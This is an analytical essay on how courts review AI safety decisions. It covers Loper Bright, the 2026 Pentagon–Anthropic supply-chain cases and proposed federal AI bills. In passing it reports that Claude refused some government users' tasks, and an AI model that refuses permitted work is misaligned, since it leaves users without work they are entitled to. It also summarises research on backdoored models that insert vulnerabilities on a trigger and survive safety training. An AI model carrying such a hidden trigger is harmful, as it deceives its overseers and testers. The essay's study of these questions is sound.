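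The Supreme Court largely closed off Bazelon's approach two years later. He had written the opinion sending back the first version of the nuclear waste rule because of inadequate procedures. In 1978 the justices unanimously reversed him in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC*, which bars courts from imposing their own idea of the "best" procedures on an agency that has followed the statute. His approach would have let courts order extra steps such as cross-examination, as the D.C. Bar recalls. (He also wrote the opinion that the Court reversed in *Baltimore Gas*.)

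*Vermont Yankee* still allows courts to demand better reasons from an agency, and in *State Farm* the Supreme Court rejected the auto safety agency's attempt to use the case to avoid giving them. But a judge who thinks an independent evaluator should have tested a model can't order the agency to use one unless a statute or the agency's own rules require it. The judge can only decide whether the agency's reasons are adequate without that testing, so if Congress wants independent testing, it will have to require it by law.

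### What *Loper Bright* changed

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Court overruled *Chevron* by a 6–3 vote in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*, a case in which fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for the government's observers on their boats. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, although under *Skidmore* they may still give weight to the agency's reading to the extent that they find it persuasive.

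*Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a guide for lawyers who defend agencies, stresses that even after the decision, courts still defer to agencies on factual findings and policy choices that are reasonable and supported by the record. Congress can also still delegate a decision to an agency by telling it to define a term or fill in the details of a scheme, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then decides how far the delegation extends and checks only whether the agency acted reasonably within it.

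If a statute barred AI models that give "meaningful help" with biological weapons, a judge would decide what "meaningful help" means, and the agency would decide whether a particular model gives it. The line is harder to draw in practice. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Implications of Law, Policy, and Federal Agency Decision-Making* (2025), Howard Shelanski, who used to run the White House office that reviews regulations, gave the example of dust and lung disease. How many people fall ill at a given concentration is a scientific question, but what counts as a "dangerous" concentration is a policy question. A company's lawyer might argue that the judge should decide what "dangerous" means because the word is in a statute.

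Justice Elena Kagan warned in her *Loper Bright* dissent that the ruling would let courts make "all manner of scientific and technical judgments", as Sohoni notes. One of her examples was deciding when a chain of amino acids is long enough to count as a "protein" under a drug law. The majority answered that a judge can listen to the agency's experts on such a question without being bound by them.

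*Seven County* suggests how hard it can be to predict whether a court will treat a question as legal or technical. The environmental statute called for a "detailed" statement. The Court said that the meaning of "detailed" was a legal question, but left it to the agency to decide whether a particular statement was detailed enough. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case complained that the Court gave this step only a few sentences and no guiding principle. The distinction matters more now that judges owe agencies no deference on law and a great deal on technical judgment.

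In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) considered how American courts would treat a licensing scheme that would require developers to demonstrate an AI model's safety before release. They concluded that Congress would need to pass a new law. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance, so an agency that tried to license frontier models under an old statute would probably lose.

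### When the company has to prove its case

The Supreme Court reviewed a licensing scheme of this kind in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025). Under a 2009 law, the FDA must refuse a new tobacco product unless the company shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Two companies applied to sell nicotine liquids in sweet flavors. The FDA refused because the companies had no strong evidence that sweet flavors help smokers quit more than tobacco flavor does. Such a benefit might have made up for the flavors' appeal to teenagers.

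The Fifth Circuit ruled for the companies, reasoning that the FDA had misled them about the evidence it wanted. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, finding that the agency's guidance had left it room to judge each application on its evidence and that the agency had not promised to accept less than it later asked for. But the FDA had also told companies that their plans for keeping the products away from children were important, and then had not looked at the plans. The Court sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to reconsider whether that mistake made any difference.

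The agency lost in *Gulf South* because it had to show that the foam was an unreasonable risk and its evidence was thin. In *Wages*, the companies had the burden of proof, and they lost because their evidence was thin. An AI agency with a law like the FDA's could refuse a model without proving that it was dangerous, as long as the agency had been fairly consistent about what evidence it wanted. That may be difficult in AI, where the useful tests change every few months.

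### How often agencies win

In a 2008 study of decisions reviewing the EPA and the federal labor board, Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein found that courts upheld about 64% of the agencies' actions under arbitrary-and-capricious review. The rate was essentially the same in disputes over what a statute meant. Judges were more likely to uphold decisions that fit the politics of the president who had appointed them, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the wording of any standard to predict how courts will rule.

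The standard of review may matter more for questions of law than those figures suggest. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker (2017) examined more than 1,500 agency readings of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The agency won about 77% of the time when the court applied *Chevron* and about 39% of the time when the court decided the question afresh. Some of that gap probably arose because judges were readier to apply *Chevron* to readings they already found reasonable.

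*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig 2025) covers the first six months after the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. In the cases studied, lower federal courts struck down new agency rules almost 84% of the time but upheld other agency actions, such as orders in individual cases, more than 60% of the time. Craig counted only cases that cited *Loper Bright*, and she thought many of the rules would have been vulnerable anyway. The figure for rules therefore doesn't show that the decision raised agencies' loss rate by 30 or 40 percentage points, a rise Sunstein had suggested would be "shockingly large". Approving a single AI model would look more like an order than a rule, so the 60% is probably the better guide, though none of the cases involved anything much like a frontier model.

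### Borrowing the applicant's analysis

None of these cases settles whether an official may simply adopt the developer's analysis. The closest precedents come from environmental law, where companies that want a permit often supply much of the study the agency relies on.

In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), the Fifth Circuit reviewed the Army Corps of Engineers' approval of an oil port in Galveston Bay. The court noted that an agency may not delegate its public duties to private parties, least of all to those with a conflict of interest. It also faulted the Corps for not analyzing the worst case, the loss of a supertanker's whole cargo. In 1986, the government withdrew the regulation behind the worst-case ruling, so agencies no longer have a general duty to do that analysis.

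*Van Abbema v. Fornell* (1986) is more useful to an AI regulator. The Corps had approved a coal-loading facility on the Mississippi River, relying partly on economic figures from the applicant. The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, allowed agencies to use an applicant's material, but not to rely on it blindly when opponents have raised specific objections. It sent the case back because the Corps had not properly checked the figures. Congress took much the same view in 2023, when it amended the environmental statute to let a project's sponsor write the environmental study but required the agency to evaluate the study independently and take responsibility for its contents.

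An official may therefore lawfully read a developer's safety case and agree with it, even if the developer wrote all of it. But the official can't leave a specific objection unanswered just because the developer seems to know best. The duty to answer objections is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on opponents who know enough to object. Landowners on the Mississippi could dispute the economics of coal, but few outsiders could have pointed out that Anthropic's classifiers were not running on its contractor platforms.

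*U.S. Telecom v. FCC* (2004) makes it difficult for an agency to let an independent evaluator decide for it. The Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators decide, market by market, which parts of their networks the big telephone companies had to share. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency may not delegate such decisions to outsiders, private or public, unless Congress has authorized it. The court reasoned that such delegation makes it unclear whom the public should hold responsible. An agency may still ask outsiders to gather facts or give advice, and it may sometimes make another body's consent a condition of approval. It could therefore pay an evaluator to test a model, but would have to draw its own conclusion from the results. Congress can authorize more, as it did when it let the FAA delegate certification work to Boeing's employees.

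An agency is also responsible for the output of the software it uses. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes a May 2026 ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Two government staff members had fed descriptions of humanities grants into ChatGPT, asking whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They adopted the answers wholesale and canceled more than 1,400 grants. The government argued that the chatbot had only provided context. The judge held that the classifications were the government's own because it had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers.

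The ruling rests on free speech and equal protection, but its reasoning should also apply to arbitrary-and-capricious review. Officials who have a few weeks to review hundreds of pages of safety case will be tempted to have a model read them, and the best model for the job may well be one of the developer's own. If the model misses a flaw, the agency will miss it too. Ascher argues that agencies should use language models only where an accountable official can meaningfully check the output, which is hard when they used the model because nobody had time to read the file.

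### Manifest error in Europe

EU judges also review complex technical assessments lightly. They normally ask whether the European Commission made a "manifest error", misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. But they demand more of its procedure than American judges can under *Vermont Yankee*.

In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying duty. The Commission refused because its expert group said that a European microscope would work as well. The Court of Justice found nothing to suggest that the group's members knew enough about the relevant sciences, and the Commission had simply followed their advice. The Court held the decision invalid. It reasoned that the more discretion an institution has, the more important it is that the institution examine the evidence carefully and impartially, hear the person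 affected and give adequate reasons. The AI Office can call on independent experts to evaluate a model, and this case suggests that it should make sure they have the relevant expertise.

The Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, may also overrule their experts. *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002) concerned an antibiotic used to make farm animals grow faster. The Council banned it for fear that it would breed resistant bacteria, although the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought the evidence of a risk to people was too weak. The lower EU court upheld the ban. The court said the institutions didn't have to wait for proof of harm, but they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk, and they had to answer the committee with reasons of comparable scientific quality. American agencies have less general freedom to err on the side of caution.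 In 2013 the D.C. Circuit rejected an EPA forecast of biofuel production because the agency had not taken "neutral aim at accuracy".

*Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005) made "manifest error" a more demanding test than it sounds. The Commission had blocked a merger of two packaging companies based on predictions about how they would behave afterwards. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, holding that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. This standard is close to what Leventhal wanted, and arguably stricter than what an American court would apply after *Seven County*.

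The AI Act gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines on developers of general-purpose models, so judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine based on their own judgment. If the AI Office ordered a developer to withdraw a model, the developer would have to show a serious fault in the Office's assessment to overturn the order. But if the Commission also fined the developer, the developer could ask the judges to decide the amount afresh.

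### An AI safety case in court

Suppose an American official has approved a model based on its developer's safety case, under a statute barring models that give "meaningful help" with biological weapons. A public health group sues, and the court accepts that the group has enough at stake to sue.

The group's best argument may be about the threshold. Anthropic's current threshold is whether a model could replace scarce experts, and a model can stay below it and still give meaningful help. If the official adopted the developer's threshold along with its evidence, she in effect interpreted the statute. After *Loper Bright*, the judge owes that interpretation no deference unless Congress told the agency to define the term, so the threshold would get closer review than the safety case's more technical claims.

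She also has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. In a case summarized by the Environmental Law Reporter (1998), the EPA declined to set a new limit on short bursts of sulfur dioxide, although by its own figures they could affect 41,500 people with asthma. The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back. The agency might have been entitled to conclude that this was not a national public health problem, but it had not said what standard it was applying. An approval that only repeated the phrase "very low but not negligible" would have the same defect.

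A court is less likely to overturn the regulator's judgment about the evidence itself. Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.1 had mixed results. Biology experts gave it middling scores, but in a crop defense exercise, generalists using the model did about as well as specialists. If she explains why planning a crop defense says little about designing a weapon, a judge will probably accept her explanation, as the Supreme Court left the auto safety agency to interpret its seatbelt studies. If she never mentions the exercise, she has arguably ignored an important aspect of the problem. And if outside reviewers have told her that the expert scores came from fewer than ten people, *Van Abbema* requires her to respond. Her lawyers can't supply that response later, and the developer can't supply it by running better tests after the lawsuit begins.

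*Baltimore Gas* would give her only limited support. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission balanced one optimistic assumption with several pessimistic ones, whereas her whole decision rests on the claim that the model is not capable enough. She could strengthen her position by assuming that the model does help, as Anthropic did for known weapons, and then asking whether the safeguards are good enough. She would need to check that the statute allows that much caution. She should also avoid putting a precise number on the risk unless she has much better data than the Consumer Product Safety Commission had in *Gulf South*.

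Even if she did all this well, a court could uphold an approval that rested on a false claim. An official could have approved Anthropic's models in February 2026 based on the company's mistaken assumption about where its classifiers ran. If nobody had questioned that assumption, nothing in the record would have contradicted her. A judge limited to that record could have found her decision careful and well reasoned while the contractor platforms were still running without filters.

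A refusal would be easier to defend, at least if the statute put the burden of proof on the developer, as the tobacco law does. The official would only have to say what was missing from the safety case and show that she had not changed her requirements without warning.

Whichever way she decided, the ruling would probably come too late to matter for that model. Lawsuits of this kind often take a year or more, and by then the developer would probably have replaced it. The usual remedy is to send the decision back for a better explanation, and the ruling would mostly guide how the official handles the next model. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for AI even before anyone sues.

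## How two courts judged the government's claims about Anthropic's models

In August and September 2026, two federal courts reviewed the Pentagon's decision to declare Anthropic too risky a supplier. One court found the government's claim baseless, while the other found "ample support" for it. Both cases concern deference to a government's claim of danger, so they bear only indirectly on a developer's claim of safety. No court has yet reviewed an official's decision to approve a frontier model.

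### The quarrel over military use

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and fire on it unsupervised. In the fall of 2025, the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably and might collect more information about Americans than its users intended, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

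On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on March 3.

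Hegseth relied on two statutes. Anthropic could challenge his use of the first, from 2010, in an ordinary trial court, and it chose the federal court in San Francisco. Challenges under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic also filed there the same day.

### What the Pentagon thought Anthropic could do

The government's technical case in California came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation if it thought the military had crossed its red lines. He also warned that the model could "drift" as Anthropic added new data, and that the department would be operating a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

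The memo did not explain how Anthropic would do any of this. The company answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. According to the California court's summary, a Claude model does not change once Anthropic has handed it over, and the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what the military types into it. Anthropic also can't patch a model like ordinary software. It has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

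The government offered no evidence against this account, and its own position kept changing. On March 17, Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern." They now feared that Anthropic would poison a future model by hiding something harmful in it before delivery.

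Poisoning is a more serious worry than a kill switch. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code until they saw a trigger, and then to insert vulnerabilities. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A department that tested such a model without knowing the trigger might well pass it. But the government's lawyers gave the California court no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss tampering, or that Anthropic had tampered with anything or meant to. Other suppliers could also poison their models.

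### Judge Lin and the missing evidence

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and she held the government to that concession. Opacity common to all the models did not justify singling out one company. The only remaining reason was that officials said they could no longer trust Anthropic, because it had criticized them in the press and, on one occasion, questioned how the military was using Claude.

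The 2010 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law about covert acts. A vendor that openly insists on a contract term, however stubbornly, is not preparing a covert act.

The government argued, in language that closely follows *Baltimore Gas*, that predictions about supply-chain risk deserved the most deferential review. Judge Lin agreed that courts owe officials deference on national security. But she held that the designation failed even under "maximum deference", because officials had no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

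She also found the decision arbitrary and capricious, partly because of how the department had made it:

- Hegseth had to determine that "less intrusive measures" would not work. He wrote that they would not, but nobody had discussed any.
- The department's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. It came from Michael, who was across the table from Anthropic in the negotiations.
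- Michael's memo is dated one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result.
- The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to square with fear of a saboteur.

Lin considered two pieces of evidence from outside the agency's record. She used Ramasamy's statement as background on the technology, which the record did not cover, and Michael's email as evidence that the official reasons were a pretext. She said her conclusions did not depend on either. Still, a judge who read only the four pages would not have learned how the military receives and tests Claude.

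On the constitutional claims, she held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished it without giving it a chance to respond. She decided to set aside the designation and bar officials from enforcing it or the broader bans. The Pentagon remained free to buy AI from another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit and Claude's refusals

Four weeks later, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product, so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation.

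Anthropic argued that words such as "manipulate" and "deny" describe hostile acts. The majority read "manipulate" as just controlling something skillfully and "deny" as declining to allow it. The test was therefore "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

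On this reading, the government could win even if Anthropic had no kill switch. The majority pointed to Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, to times when those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. The majority wrote that this dispute had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

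Lin had considered similar incidents and gave them little weight. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In another, according to Michael, an unnamed Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor, questioning Claude's use in a military operation. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

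The two courts could agree on all these facts and still reach different results, depending on which risk they considered. The incidents are trivial as evidence that Anthropic is likely to sabotage the military, but they are good evidence that Claude might refuse something an officer wants done, because Claude had already refused government users. Courthouse News reported that the Pentagon, too, said Claude had turned down some of its tasks.

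At the hearing in May, Katsas told the lawyers to forget about the kill switch, since the department would still have an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). "This is a fundamental black box," Rao added, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust, because Anthropic might announce new red lines later. This makes some sense, because an officer who can't inspect a model's reasoning has to rely on the company that trained it, and she may not trust a company she is fighting with. But the same argument applies to any vendor that has annoyed the Pentagon, so a court that accepts it also needs a way to tell real distrust from a grudge.

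The majority said that assessments of national security call for "more deference". The same three judges had taken the same view in April, when they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict. In September, the majority concluded that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility.

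Anthropic's assurances about Claude's character did not help its case. The opinion includes Kaplan's account of how training makes Claude follow a set of principles, along with Amodei's remark that it gives the model a "personality". Those statements might reassure a safety researcher, but a commander might take them to mean that the vendor has decided what the software will and won't do. The majority counted the built-in restrictions as support for the Pentagon's decision.

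The restrictions trained into Claude are separate from those in the contract, however, and this affects the strength of the government's case. Lin found that the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons in the military's version were only contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The two sides had not been negotiating about Claude's trained-in refusals, such as its refusal to help make biological weapons. The government's fear makes most sense as a prediction that Anthropic would one day train its contractual limits into Claude without telling anyone.

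The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It also held that prompt notice after the exclusion was enough. The 2018 law lets the government delay notice in urgent national security cases.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, thought the majority had misread the statute. In the passages that CCIA quotes, she said Congress wrote it to deal with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had not deceived anyone, because it had stated its limits in a contract that the department could read.

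Henderson used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the law's legislative history. Much depends on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". Judges often read a catch-all phrase in light of the items listed before it. Sabotage and adding malicious functions are both hostile acts, which suggests that the manipulation must be hostile too. The text also supports the majority's reading. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and it wrote "any person" in 2018 where the 2010 law has "adversary". That change counts against Henderson's reading, though Congress may only have wanted to cover criminals and rogue employees as well as foreign governments.

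Under the majority's definition, Henderson wrote, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit on its product that the department considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating the product. The definition would then cover much ordinary commerce, because software licenses routinely restrict what a buyer may do. A vendor that honestly warned the Pentagon about a use its product could not handle, and put the warning in the contract, could fall into the same legal category as a company that had planted spyware. At the hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", Courthouse News reported.

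The only outside brief on the government's side came from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, which restates its position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that a vendor who can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk whatever its motives, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. Both points are reasonable. Michael said, for example, that Anthropic had proposed that the military phone it in real time for an exception to a red line, and no commander would want to depend on that call. But the department could have avoided this risk by buying a different model, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The think tank does not really answer Henderson's objection that Congress did not make hard bargaining a form of sabotage.

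### Why the courts disagreed

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Actions under review | The president's ban, the contractor boycott and the designation | Exclusion from the department's supply chain |
| Altering a deployed model | Unfounded, and the government stopped defending the claim | Not among the main reasons for the result |
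| AI as a black box | True of every model, so no reason to single out Claude | A reason for concern, in the judges' questions |
| National security | Officials get deference but need an articulable basis | Officials get "more deference" |
| Anthropic's assurances | Accepted, because nobody rebutted them | Its account of built-in restrictions supported the exclusion |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

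Much of the split over whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk comes from the wording of the statutes. One refers to "any person" and the other to an "adversary", and a stubborn American supplier fits the first term much more easily.

The courts were also reviewing different actions. The ban before Lin covered agencies with no national security role, and the government conceded that no statute allowed the other measure before her, a boycott of Anthropic by military contractors. Both looked like punishment. The exclusion before the D.C. Circuit applied only to the department's own supply chain and looked more like a purchasing decision.

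Neither difference explains why the courts disagreed about motive, since they were looking at largely the same events. Lin relied on Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit saw Anthropic as having turned down an essential term. The statutes also don't explain why the courts treated alternatives differently, since both laws require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin refused to accept a bare assertion that none were, while the D.C. Circuit let the exclusion stand.

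The judges' attitudes to the record probably mattered more than the law. The department's reasons in the D.C. Circuit also came largely from an under secretary's memorandum, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Lin took thin paperwork and a rushed timetable as signs that the stated reasons were not the real ones. Her ruling is in the tradition of *State Farm*, in which officials lose if they can't explain their decisions. The D.C. Circuit's ruling was closer to *Baltimore Gas*, but the Pentagon had done nothing like the nuclear regulators' work on their own uncertainties. The court's deference therefore rested mostly on the subject and on who was deciding.

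### The request for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and precedents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

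The conflict over notice may be Anthropic's best point. In August, a month before the Anthropic decision, the D.C. Circuit held in *Hesai* that the Pentagon must normally let a company see and rebut the unclassified evidence before labeling it a Chinese military company. Lin relied on that decision. The government can answer that the 2018 law, unlike the one in *Hesai*, expressly allows late notice in an emergency, but the government would then have to show that there was an emergency. That could be difficult because Hegseth gave Anthropic up to six months to keep supplying the model after calling it a danger.

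The request for a rehearing by the full court was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed pro-government rulings. That is a small sample, and the full court rehears very few decisions. When it does agree to rehear a case, it usually vacates the panel's judgment while it reconsiders.

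Until then, both rulings stand. The government can't use the 2010 law against Anthropic or enforce the wider bans, but under the 2018 law the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

### Two models switched off without published reasons

The Pentagon had to write down its reasons, but the Commerce Department gave Anthropic no details of its concern when it ordered the company in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A company that sells to the public seldom knows its users' nationalities, so such an order can easily become a general ban. This one did, until the department lifted it about three weeks later.

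Critics such as the Center for American Progress objected less to the department's concern than to what they saw as licensing without a vote in Congress. The administration's defenders deny that any licensing system exists. They could add that, if Anthropic was right about the reason for the order, officials had learned of a flaw in a powerful hacking model's safeguards. Officials would then have had to act quickly, and a public explanation might have shown attackers where the flaw was.

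That is a good reason not to publish the details, but a weaker reason to withhold them from Anthropic, which would have to fix the flaw, or from a judge, who can read classified evidence in private. The public cannot tell whether the department had found a serious flaw, overreacted to a minor one, or was warning the company four months after the Pentagon dispute began.

A lawsuit might not have revealed much either. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual authority for such orders, exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's judicial review provisions, so Anthropic could not have brought the ordinary claim that the order was arbitrary and capricious. It would have had to rely mainly on constitutional arguments like those it used to win in California.

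### From claims of danger to claims of safety

Lin believed Anthropic's engineers without deferring to them. Their statements were sworn and specific, and the government had offered nothing to contradict them, so she had no factual dispute to resolve. If a plaintiff's expert had disagreed, the same statements would have been one side's evidence. They also concerned things the Pentagon could check for itself, such as whether an outside company can reach a model on its servers. Lin's ruling does not justify accepting a claim that a model can't help anyone design a weapon without verifying it, and that claim is much harder to check.

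The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't help developers either, but it could help an official who relies on a developer's safety claims. Suppose the Pentagon accepted a vendor's word that its model was safe for autonomous weapons, and someone with the right to sue challenged the decision. The government would ask for "more deference" here too, and a court that agreed might never examine the vendor's tests. A civilian agency that approved a chatbot would have a weaker claim to that deference, because the D.C. Circuit put so much weight on military need. The agency might still ask for it, since frontier AI laws cover risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

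Anthropic's safety claim in this dispute was that Claude was not safe enough for two military uses. Neither court decided whether that was true. The claim put at risk an agreement worth up to $200 million, and there is usually good reason to believe a company that criticizes its own product with that much money at stake. Anthropic also had moral objections to both uses, so its warning was not a purely technical judgment. But officials who want developers to be candid about what their models can't do should be wary of treating such warnings as hostility. A group of 38 people who work in AI told Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

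Lin's finding on notice is the most useful to a regulator. She found that the Pentagon's assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how the technology works, which Anthropic could easily have cleared up. Officials can show a developer their technical reasoning before they act, and have their own engineers check the reply, without deferring to the developer. If Michael had asked Anthropic in February whether it could switch off a deployed model, the government might not have spent months in court backing away from its claim that Anthropic could.

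## Who would have to prove that a model is dangerous: two proposed federal laws

When federal officials acted against Anthropic in 2026, they relied on laws about military suppliers and exports. Congress has never passed a law on when the government may block an AI model for being too dangerous, but two proposals show how differently it could write one. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the House in July 2026 with the backing of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Anthropic wrote the other, a draft bill it was circulating to congressional offices when Politico published it on October 16.

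Both proposals would require the government to show that a model is dangerous, rather than requiring the developer to prove it safe before release, as a drug company must do for a new drug. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can block a model, and a court may later review whether that was reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department must persuade a judge first.

Both proposals define catastrophe much as California's SB 53 does. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and must come from one of a few sources, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

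### Block first, argue later

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" one. Because "present or impending" describes the risk rather than the disaster, a model that might well help someone build a weapon next year could qualify today.

The process starts with a provisional order, for which the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but if the Secretary thinks there is no time for that, the Secretary can issue the order without waiting and explain why in writing. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. It must describe what creates the risk and what would get the order lifted. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic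 less information than this in June.

The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase, but federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending a contractor and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts borrowed that meaning, the Secretary would not have to show that the danger was more likely than not. The burden is also lighter than it sounds because the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, decides whether the evidence is adequate.

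A final order requires a full written finding, with facts and reasons, and lasts for 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. This requirement does not apply if no methods have been published, which gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish any.

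Suppose the developer requests a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide. The decision comes on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The final order could then keep the model off the market until day 135 without a renewal. Mythos 5.1 had a successor in less than half that time. A developer couldn't avoid the order by releasing a slightly altered copy, because the order normally covers modified versions and any later model trained largely on the blocked model's outputs.

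The developer can sue only after the final order, in the federal district court in Washington, and can then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The judge can suspend or overturn the order only if it is arbitrary and capricious or otherwise contrary to law. Under that standard, the judge mostly defers to the Secretary's assessment of the evidence.

Under this arrangement, courts ordinarily cannot review a provisional order if the Secretary lets it expire without issuing a final one. The June shutdown of Anthropic's two models lasted about three weeks, well within the 45 days. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. That exception does not clearly cover a claim that a particular order was retaliation, which is the kind of claim Anthropic won on in California. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional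 claims, so one might hear the case anyway, but a developer could not rely on that.

### Persuade a judge first

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The department would have to make its own detailed case that the model poses a risk, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public.

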